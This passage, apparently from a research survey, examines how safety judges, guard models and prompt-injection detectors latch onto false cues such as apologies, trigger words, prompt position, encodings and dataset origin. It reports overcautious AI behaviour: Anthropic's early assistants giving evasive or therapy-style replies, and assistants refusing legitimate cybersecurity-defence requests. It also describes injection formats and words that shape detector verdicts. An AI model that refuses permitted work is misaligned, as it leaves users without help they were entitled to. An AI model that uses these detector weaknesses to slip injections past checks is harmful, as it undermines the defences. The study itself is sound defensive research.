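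The net preference for the apologetic copy was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 76 for GPT-4o mini. Six more judges, from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, fell between 39 and 67. Two judges did not favour the apology. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, and Command R preferred the copy without it by 49 points. Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work, makes both models. All 11 judges date from 2023 or 2024, so these results are for an older generation of models.

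The effect looks large when the texts are otherwise identical, because a judge that tends to avoid ties can base its choice only on the apology. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different models and added the apology to one model's replies. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 10 to 13 points with four other judges, but fell by 8 points with Command R.

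Agreement with human ratings does not protect against this. If most of the safe replies in a test set apologise, a judge can match the human labels by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less biased. This finding also casts some doubt on the counts from WildGuardMix, because a version of GPT-4 supplied the training labels.

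The experiment's implications for red-teaming data are less clear. The judges were general-purpose models following an instruction, and they may have picked up the association from ordinary safety training, in which assistants learn to apologise when they refuse. The results suggest that judges give too much credit for a refusal, but because the replies were a mix of harmful and harmless, they don't isolate the case in which both replies are harmless.

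### Anthropic's assistants in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early account of over-cautious assistants. Anthropic trained them with two kinds of comparison that Ganguli and colleagues also used. Workers picked the more helpful reply when asking for help and the more harmful one when attacking, and in both cases they continued the conversation from the reply they chose. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red teaming.

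At an earlier stage of the project, many of the resulting assistants gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions". They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing to answer probably earns a very good score on red-teaming prompts, and an assistant only has to recognise harmful requests to know when to do it. Learning to give good help is harder. During training, the assistant's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range.

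Bai and colleagues also blamed the instruction to pick the more harmful reply. A single comparison carries the same information whether workers pick the better or the worse reply, but the chosen reply continues the conversation, so later comparisons started from an exchange that had already gone badly. The data therefore held many examples of what to avoid, but after the opening turn they did not show what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. They recommended having workers choose the best reply instead, although some workers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harm while also choosing the least harmful reply.

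The instruction may have had another effect when neither reply was harmful. A worker hoping to provoke harm on the next turn has a better chance after a reply that engages with the subject than after a flat refusal. Every choice made for that reason would train the preference model to rate engaging replies as worse. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. This should have removed some of these cases, but it is unclear how many remained.

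Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave a simpler explanation, which was that the assistants were evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so a worker who judges only harm has no reason to mark it down. A footnote mentions the instruction to pick the more harmful reply as another possible cause.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the criterion caused the problem, the preference model correctly learned what the workers had rewarded, and collecting different conversations under the same criterion might not have helped much. If selection caused it, adding harmless answers on sensitive subjects to the data would have helped.

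Some evidence suggests that the criterion mattered. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Assistants trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness then became less harmless late in training, and their lead over assistants trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the earlier work. A separate model, trained to predict red-teamers' ratings of how well an attack had succeeded, scored the same kind of assistant as less harmful as training went on. The workers for the new tests came from a different company, so the new instruction may not explain the whole difference from the earlier work.

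*Constitutional AI* also introduced a training method that replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's comparisons of pairs of replies, based on written principles. The assistant that wrote those replies had already been trained on revised replies that were rarely evasive, and the final assistant was almost never evasive. When over-trained, however, it could add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. Heavy optimisation against a preference model can therefore produce exaggerated replies even when the labels do not favour evasion. This makes the earlier therapy advice weaker evidence that the preference model had mistaken engagement for harm.

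### Why preference models scored below chance

Better evidence comes from the preference models themselves. Bai and colleagues trained them on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%. Models trained only on red-teaming comparisons did far worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and vice versa.

A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would pick the right reply about half the time. To score well below that, it must consistently prefer the reply that workers found less helpful. The engagement claim could explain this preference, since the reply that does less of what the user asked usually wins in red-teaming pairs but usually loses in helpfulness pairs.

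Features other than refusal could produce the same reversal. Workers who want help may prefer long, detailed and confident replies, while in red-teaming pairs such replies give an attacker more to object to or use. A preference model that learned to favour short, vague replies would then score below chance on helpfulness even if it could not recognise a refusal. Comparing pairs of similar length and detail would help separate the effect of refusal from the effect of these other features.

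A model might also learn to reward replies that break with the assistant's earlier ones. In red-teaming data, the earlier replies are the ones workers chose as more harmful, so the better next reply often departs from them, whereas in helpfulness data the earlier replies are the more helpful ones and the better next reply continues in the same way. This is speculation, but it can be tested on opening turns, where there are no earlier replies to break with. If this were the main cause, accuracy on those turns should be close to 50%.

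Careless labelling is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In other data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But random errors only pull accuracy towards 50%. To push it below 50%, the errors would have to lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in their data, but that doesn't show there was one in Anthropic's.

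It is also possible that the models learned the right rule for their training data. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the less compliant reply is better. A model trained only on conversations of that kind cannot learn from them that the more compliant reply is better when someone wants a recipe. On this view, the below-chance scores show that the model applied a rule outside its proper range, which is still a selection effect. They do not show that it would misjudge a harmless answer to a question about poisons.

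Models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of comparison, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that such models may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. If so, adding ordinary requests for help confines the shortcut to prompts that look dangerous rather than removing it, which would be consistent with the counts from WildGuardMix. This would also explain why assistants trained with both kinds of data still overreacted to even remotely sensitive questions.

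### False alarms on harmless answers

Most guards are usable in ordinary conversation, which they would not be if they treated every answer as harmful. Rao and colleagues tested several guards as filters on a chatbot, using 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Without a filter, the chatbot refused none of them. With WildGuard screening both prompts and replies, it refused one (0.4%). With an older guard, the "defensive" version of Aegis-Guard, it refused 16%.

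WildGuard, the guard that Feng and colleagues found most sensitive to refusal sentences, raised hardly any false alarms on harmless answers to harmless prompts. The two findings are compatible. WildGuard's training data included thousands of compliant answers to prompts made by the same method as the test prompts, so the engagement claim predicts few false alarms here. It predicts more for harmless answers to prompts that WildGuard classifies as dangerous, which this test did not cover.

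TRACE, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers 18 guards. Their average F1 score was 75.8 on prompts and 70.5 on replies. PolyGuard 8B flagged 9.1% of safe prompts, and YuFeng-XGuard 8B flagged 14.8% of safe replies. Because these two rates come from different guards, they do not establish that replies attract more false alarms than prompts.

The false positive rate on replies counts against the broadest version of the engagement claim, that a guard flags every reply that engages with the prompt. In TRACE, 43% of prompts and 55% of replies are safe. If safe prompts mostly received safe answers, those answers make up roughly three quarters of the safe replies. Such a guard would therefore have a false positive rate of at least 75%, about five times that of YuFeng-XGuard.

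The guards also err in different directions. Google's ShieldGemma guards and Llama Guard 2 had much higher error rates on safe content than on unsafe content. Six others, including WildGuard and the large Llama Guard 3, made errors more often on unsafe content. Too much credit for refusals would make a guard miss unsafe content, but so would a high threshold or an unfamiliar attack. A general penalty for answering should instead have produced higher error rates on safe content.

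TRACE cannot settle the narrower claim. Its false positive rate for replies combines refusals, ordinary answers and harmless answers to unsafe prompts, and only the last group would reveal the problem. Its labels also come mostly from a majority vote of three language models. If those models and a guard both mislabeled a harmless answer as harmful, the benchmark would count the guard as correct.

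Individual errors can also be mistaken for a penalty on answering. In one TRACE example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. The guard had also flagged the user's question, so the subject alone was enough to trigger it.

### Hard cases

The claim assumes that one can tell an answer from a refusal and a harmless reply from a harmful one, but this is difficult with some replies.

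If a person writes that they have been hurting themselves, a good reply might ask whether they are safe now, respond to what they said and tell them where to find help. A flat refusal contains nothing dangerous, but it may well be more harmful than that reply because it could leave the person alone in a crisis. An evaluator can rate the refusal as more harmful only if its definition of harm includes failing to help. The therapy advice from Anthropic's early assistants is also hard to classify. When it is offered to everyone who complains about anything, its wording is supportive but it ignores what the person said, so in substance it is closer to evasion than engagement.

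A history of the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway can harmlessly describe the attackers, the victims and the emergency response, but it becomes dangerous if it includes a usable description of how the attackers made the gas. The two versions engage with the same subject and might differ by only one paragraph in ten. Rao and colleagues included harmless questions about historical events in their training data for this sort of reason. A useful test would give an evaluator two accounts of equal length and detail, only one of which contained the dangerous paragraph. An evaluator that judged answers by whether they engaged with the subject would give both similar scores.

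A reply that refuses and then supplies the harmful detail anyway counts as engagement, because it provides what the user asked for. Feng and colleagues made such replies artificially, but similar texts now occur naturally because many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Wu and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to hide mace from airport security. In its reasoning, the model described ways to do this, then it declined in its final reply. An evaluator that judged the whole text safe because of the refusal would miss the instructions. The guards in TRACE had an average F1 of 66.3 on reasoning, lower than on final replies, though this may also be because most guards were never trained on reasoning.

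In some domains, any detailed answer is harmful. Sexual material involving children is the clearest example, and working instructions for making a nerve agent are another. When a request can't be fulfilled harmlessly, an evaluator is right to treat fulfilling it as harm, and collecting more data would not change that rule. It would be a mistake to apply the rule to related questions, such as how a parent can recognise grooming.

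Even here, an assistant can explain why it will not help. Rao and colleagues class some replies that steer the user elsewhere as refusals, whereas *Constitutional AI* describes an assistant that explains its objections as engaging with the request. The same reply could therefore count for or against the engagement claim, depending on which definition a researcher uses. Treating flat refusals, explained refusals and harmless answers as three separate groups would be safer. The safe replies added to Aegis 2.0 are mainly explained refusals, so the low sensitivity of the Nemotron guards is weak evidence of how they treat harmless answers.

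### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only the share of harmless answers in a safety evaluator's training data. Bai and colleagues came fairly close by varying their data mixtures, but each step replaced red-teaming prompts with ordinary ones, so the prompts changed along with the replies. *Constitutional AI* kept red-teaming prompts and used less evasive replies, but it also changed who labelled the replies and by what standard. Feng and colleagues compared finished guards that differed in many other ways.

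A direct test would replace some of the harmless refusals with harmless answers to the same prompts, while keeping the harmful replies, labelling rules, base model and dataset size the same. In WildGuardMix, replacing half of the refusals to harmful prompts would lower the share of compliant replies that are harmful from 78% to 52%. The overall proportion of harmful replies would not change, so it could not explain any change in the evaluator's scores. Many harmful prompts have no harmless answer, so researchers would need to start with requests that permit one, such as questions about how a poison works.

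After training, each test prompt would need four replies: a harmless answer, a plain refusal, a harmful answer, and the same harmful answer with a refusal sentence added. The gap between the evaluator's scores for the harmless answer and the plain refusal measures how much it treats answering at all as harm. The gap between its scores for the two harmful answers measures how much credit it gives for refusal wording. If selection is responsible, the first gap should shrink as harmless answers replace refusals in the training data. The second might not shrink at all, because the new data would still contain almost no harmful replies that include a refusal.

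## Attack wording and dataset origin as false signals

The wording of a prompt can change a guard's verdict even when the guard's task is to judge the reply. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and replies. Some replies may be worse after an unsafe prompt, since "yes, that works" can endorse anything, but probably too few to explain a 42-point rise. The narrower engagement claim predicts this pattern, although the test does not separate answers from refusals.

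A prompt can look dangerous because of what it asks for, but also because of false signals: words that attackers often use, its position or format, or its resemblance to the dataset that supplied the attacks. Most experiments on these signals concern prompt injection, such as instructions planted in an email.

### Words common in attacks

One detector in *PIDS-Bench* is a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, so its weights show which words count most towards an attack. Apart from very common words such as "the" and "you", these included "system", "tool", "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". Terms for overriding instructions also appear in 23% of the benchmark's 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections. When a user asked for help writing a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that would resist hijacking, the detector put the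 probability of an attack at 0.85.

A stronger detector did only somewhat better. It was built on DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. It had an F1 score of nearly 0.99 on the benchmark's ordinary test but still flagged 31% of the 872 harmless prompts.

Li and colleagues designed a diagnostic set to test whether single words matter when the rest of the prompt stays the same. They insert a word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into a harmless prompt. In a control copy, they insert a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If a detector relies on trigger words, the trigger word should raise the rejection rate and the control word should not. They report this pattern but give no rejection rates for the control words.

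The reported rates come from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one to three words typical of injections ("trigger words"). *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains the reason for such a test: a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may appear strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts. Li and colleagues ran five detectors on the 113 prompts with three trigger words, then deleted those words and ran the detectors again. They also tested the detectors on ordinary harmless prompts from two other collections. The figures are percentages of harmless prompts flagged.

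| Detector | Ordinary prompts | NotInject, three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues describe a rise of up to 50% from inserting a single trigger word. Lakera Guard shows the same gap between ordinary prompts and NotInject, but the two sets contain different prompts, and those in NotInject have three trigger words. In the deletion test, which is a fairer comparison, the words account for 30 points for ProtectAI and 11 for Lakera Guard, so most of Lakera Guard's false alarms must come from something else in the prompts, perhaps their subject or phrasing. The FMOPS and deepset detectors flagged about two thirds of ordinary prompts, so their high rates on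 NotInject are weak evidence about the effect of trigger words.

These five systems are classifiers separate from the assistant. Li and colleagues also tested defended models, which are assistants fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. They used versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with one of two methods, StruQ or SecAlign, and asked each model whether each NotInject prompt was an injection. The defended Llama models wrongly answered yes for 12% and 16% of the prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. With Mistral, the rate rose from 3% to 15% under StruQ but fell to zero under SecAlign.

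Defended models may behave differently when they have to act on a text instead of classifying it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defended models on 61 harmless texts containing trigger words and found that StruQ refused about 70% of them, whatever the context. SecAlign refused 3–7% of the general texts and 45–65% of the security texts, so its signal seems to be a trigger word combined with a security topic. The exact rates are uncertain with only 61 texts, but the gap between SecAlign's rates in the two contexts is large.

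General-purpose guard models raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. Lek and colleagues tested eight such models on 113 harmless prompts at each level. The figures are false positive rates in percent.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
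| WildGuard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, the only model in the table from 2026. Rates across the two studies range from 0% to 88% on the prompts with three trigger words.

A low rate on NotInject does not prove that a guard can tell harmless prompts from injections, since a guard that cannot detect injections at all would also score zero. In *PIDS-Bench*, the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught only 42% of injections. General guards are trained mainly on requests for harmful content, so words other than those typical of injections may mislead them. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of these and the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, although neither family exceeded 4% on NotInject. The words that mislead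 an evaluator seem to depend on which attacks its developers collected.

### Position and format

In a typical injection, the planted instruction comes after legitimate content. A model trained on such examples can learn to distrust whatever comes late in a prompt. To test for this, Li and colleagues put two unrelated multiple-choice questions into one prompt and asked defended models to answer both. They counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so the count includes questions that a model silently skipped. These are the percentages refused on questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects:

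| Defended model | Question in first place | Question in second place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Another possible explanation for the Llama figures is the prompt template, which put the second question in a separate slot marked as input. StruQ trains a model to prioritize text in the instruction slot over text in the data slot, so a model that skipped the second question may have been behaving as its developers intended. The Mistral template put both questions in the user's instruction, so the Mistral figures are better evidence of a position effect. In a test with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

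Li and colleagues also tested whether defended models do worse on topics missing from their training data, and they report large losses of accuracy on science, mathematics and general knowledge. However, five of the six average accuracies from this test match the averages from the two-question prompts. The losses may therefore be the position effect again, so I would not count them as separate evidence about topics.

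Position effects can also have causes other than training data. Lek and colleagues placed the decisive harmful phrase at different positions in prompts padded with filler, and several guards did worse when it came early in a long prompt. They attribute this partly to the architecture of models that read from left to right. This kind of error would also tend to make guards miss harmful prompts, whereas a shortage of harmless training examples mostly causes false alarms.

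In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) changed the training data and kept the model the same, which gives much more direct evidence about selection. The original training set had 4,212 synthetic prompts. Akhi added 24 attacks in unusual formats. Fifteen hid the instruction in an encoding, such as base64 or reversed text, and nine split it into pieces for the target model to reassemble. Akhi then tested both versions of the detector on 200 new prompts, half of them harmless, in encodings and layouts that were not in the dataset. The figures are the percentages of prompts classified correctly, averaged over three training runs.

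| Test prompts | Without the 24 attacks | With the 24 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3 | 96.0 |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Split, malicious | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Split, harmless | 76.7 | 35.3 |

All 24 labels were correct, but every encoded prompt in the training set was an attack. The detector learned to flag the encoded format, and its false positive rate on harmless encoded prompts rose from 8% to about 91%.

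The false alarms would not have shown up on Akhi's main test, because none of its harmless prompts used such formats. On that test, the same 24 examples raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%. The experiment used only 50 prompts for each row of the table and a synthetic training set, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. An operator whose users never send encoded text might accept the false alarms, but programmers who ask an assistant to decode a string would not.

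Published detectors have similar faults. ProtectAI v2 flagged 88% of Akhi's harmless encoded prompts, and the deepset detector flagged all of them. The deepset detector also flagged all 322 harmless prompts that combined a task with a quoted document, but only 3% of plain factual questions. People commonly use assistants to summarise or translate documents, so flagging such prompts would be a serious fault in practice.

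Format matters in prompts from public collections too. *PIDS-Bench* marks harmless prompts that contain explicit instruction-like phrasing, such as "act as a" or "imagine you are". The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the others. Within one part of a single collection, the rates were 63% and 38%, so differences between collections cannot explain the whole effect.

### Traces of the source dataset

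The false alarm rate also varied by dataset. The same detector flagged 37% of the harmless security-related prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. The harmless training examples in *PIDS-Bench* included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts, but nothing from LMSYS. A prompt's source still predicted false alarms after the researchers controlled for instruction-like phrasing, though less strongly than the phrasing did.

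This signal is especially useful to a classifier trained on merged datasets when each source supplies only one label, as in Reflex-Guard's training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) set out to measure how much such cues inflate test results. The benchmark combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 for most tests. Of these, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both.

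The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Fomin evaluated it in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every dataset is therefore likely to appear in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others, so recognising the style of a training dataset helps little.

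Fomin compared the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the classifier went from misranking about one pair in 250 to about one in 11. Across four language models from three families, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

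Part of this drop might come from the pooled AUC, which treats scores as comparable even though a different classifier scored each left-out dataset. Results for single datasets avoid this problem, and some also show large losses. On a collection of workplace emails from the energy company Enron, all harmless, the classifier's accuracy was 99.2% when its training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it did not, so its false positive rate rose from about 1% to 17%. On another collection, SafeGuard, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

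Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This shows that the information is available, but not that the attack detector uses it. The direction in activation space that the detector uses overlaps with the directions that best identify datasets, far more than it would by chance. But some overlap is inevitable, because wholly malicious datasets differ from wholly harmless ones partly in the malice of their prompts. Even a perfect detector would therefore share some information with a classifier that names the source.

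To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin then calculated how much of its weight each feature keeps in the worst case:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

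A feature with retention near 1 matters about as much whichever dataset is left out, so Fomin treats it as stable. If retention is below 0.5, the feature counts as a shortcut, because at least half its weight depended on one dataset. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Gemma-3-27B. Eight of Llama's 14 hardly distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts, so checking only which prompts activate them would not have identified them as shortcuts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single dataset. These counts depend on the chosen cutoff of 0.5. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff rises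 from 0.3 to 0.7.

A feature with low retention may detect a real attack rather than an artefact. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password. No other dataset specialises in this attack, apart from a small one that Fomin merged into Mosscap. A feature that correctly recognised attempts to extract a password could therefore lose its weight when Mosscap was left out, and the formula would class it as a shortcut. Leave-one-dataset-out testing has the same ambiguity, because removing a dataset can remove a whole type of attack as well as a style of writing. In Akhi's experiment, accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to 75.5% when the test included attack types absent from training, and in repeated runs every missed attack belonged to one of those types.

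Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 point because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard repairs also failed to close it. Datasets with only one label do not fully explain the gap either, since it was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both malicious and harmless prompts. The results establish that cross-validation on merged datasets greatly overstates how well these classifiers will work on a new source. They do not show how much of the performance loss comes from recognising datasets and how much from meeting unfamiliar attacks.

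### Requests from people defending computers

People who defend computer systems have to write about exploits and malware, so they use many of the same words as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. The Scale AI study measured refusals by three assistants from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), not verdicts by safety evaluators. Its count of refusals included vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional.

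The assistants refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they separated them by keyword, so the groups may also involve different tasks. Refusals reached 34% for malware analysis and 44% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack).

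The overall rate implies that only about 5% of requests contained the listed terms, and that these requests accounted for roughly one refusal in eight. So a list of forbidden words cannot explain most of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by trying to predict the refusals. A predictor that used only attack terms and statements of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of the whole request as a list of numbers, reached 0.827. The assistants apparently responded to how much the request as a whole resembled harmful ones, which individual words only partly determine.

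Saying that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. The assistants refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves contributed to the refusals. The assistants refused half of the requests that contained both an attack term and a statement of authorisation.

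Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often claim to be authorised, and that models have learned to treat the claim as a sign of an attack. Attack datasets could teach this association. Akhi's dataset, for example, has a category of attacks in which the writer claims to be an administrator, but no matching category of harmless prompts. The developers of the three assistants have not published their safety training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same gap.

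## What experiments comparing adversarial and ordinary data found

Detectors trained on attacks often do badly on harmless text from new sources, but adversarial collection may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in topic, platform, age and labelling rules. To find out, researchers have to compare adversarial with ordinary collection and keep everything else the same. In the experiments that come closest to this, writers try to fool the same kind of model that their examples will later train. The red-teamers studied by Ganguli and colleagues instead attacked an assistant, and the evaluator was trained on the results.

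### Why existing datasets cannot settle the question

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple classifier on six public abuse detection datasets. Three were close to random samples, with extra abusive posts added. The creators of the other three picked topics or search terms that attract abuse.

The most widely used of the six, published by Waseem and Hovy in 2016, belongs to the second group. Many of its tweets discuss women as football commentators, and words such as "football" and "sport" occur almost only in its abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues used 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport" to test a classifier trained on this dataset. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most about 5% were, so its false positive rate was at least about 68%.

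The problem did not show up in cross-validation, where the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 on the Waseem and Hovy data. On the other five datasets, it scored between 53 and 62. Classifiers trained on the two largest near-random datasets scored about 85 on each other's data. Removing 25 topic words from the Waseem and Hovy data lowered the cross-validation score to 74.7.

This is good evidence that the classifier learned the topic, but weaker evidence about what caused the differences between the six datasets. The datasets came from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, and their share of abusive posts ranged from 10% to 58%. In the Waseem and Hovy data, a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could also have learned that person's style.

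Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of these differences by drawing both kinds of sample from the same collection. They took 20,000 posts at random, then 20,000 that contained topic words such as "immigration" or "feminism", and repeated this with a second collection. Averaged over the abusive and harmless classes, F1 was 6.6 points lower for the topic samples than for the random ones in one collection and 2.7 points lower in the other, compared with a gap of up to 18 points between near-random and topic-based datasets in the earlier study. The two collections differed from each other by 16 points even when both samples were random, so the source of the text mattered more than the sampling. However, Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so their results show how hard each kind was to classify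 but not how well a classifier would transfer to the other kind.

If workers could choose between attacking a model and writing ordinary examples, those who chose to attack might be more skilled or more patient, which would also affect their examples. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, vocabulary, care and other traits, including those that researchers cannot list in advance. If both groups also work from the same material, any difference in the data comes from the task or from chance, and the part due to chance shrinks as the number of workers grows.

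### Question-writers assigned at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 crowdworkers write questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, five per passage, and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool the model BERT, try to fool the model ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. All workers earned $0.75 per passage. Those facing a model saw its answers and earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction to fool a model, the feedback and the bonus.

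The researchers then built three training sets of equal size, with about 11,300 questions each. The first contained every question that had fooled BERT. For each passage with at least one such question, the second set contained the same number of questions drawn at random from everything the attackers had written about that passage, and the third contained the same number from the ordinary group. They made three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

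The researchers trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa ten times on each set. They tested the models on three older adversarial question sets and 12 outside datasets on subjects including biomedicine, news and school textbooks. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, calculated from the published scores for the BERT-based sets.

| Model trained | Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve outside tests |
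| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, drawn at random | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, successful only | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, drawn at random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, successful only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial, drawn at random | 24.0 | 34.5 |
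| ELECTRA | Adversarial, successful only | 20.6 | 29.5 |

Kaushik and colleagues concluded that training on adversarial data usually improves results on other adversarial tests and worsens them on outside ones. The averages are consistent with this, but the size of the loss depends heavily on which adversarial questions the researchers kept. Models trained on a random draw of the questions lost between one and three points on the outside tests, while models trained only on questions that had fooled the model under attack lost between six and ten. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the failed attacks. Some of it may be due to wrong labels, because a question with a wrongly marked answer also counts as fooling the model, and the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

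One of the 12 outside datasets, DROP, was itself built adversarially, so the averages slightly understate how much training on adversarial questions lowers scores on the others. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on randomly drawn adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. Without DROP, the average decrease in its outside scores doubles to 2.6 points.

The kinds of question differed too. In a sample of 100 from each BERT-based set, 18 of the randomly drawn adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Attackers also asked fewer questions beginning with "when" or "who". They had probably noticed that BERT answered those well, so they concentrated on its weak points and left gaps in the data's coverage of other questions.

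Other data can fill such gaps. When the researchers added 23,100 existing ordinary questions to each set, the randomly drawn attacks still raised RoBERTa's score on the adversarial tests by about eight points, and lowered its score on the outside tests by less than one point. Adding only successful attacks lowered its score on the outside tests by more than five points.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

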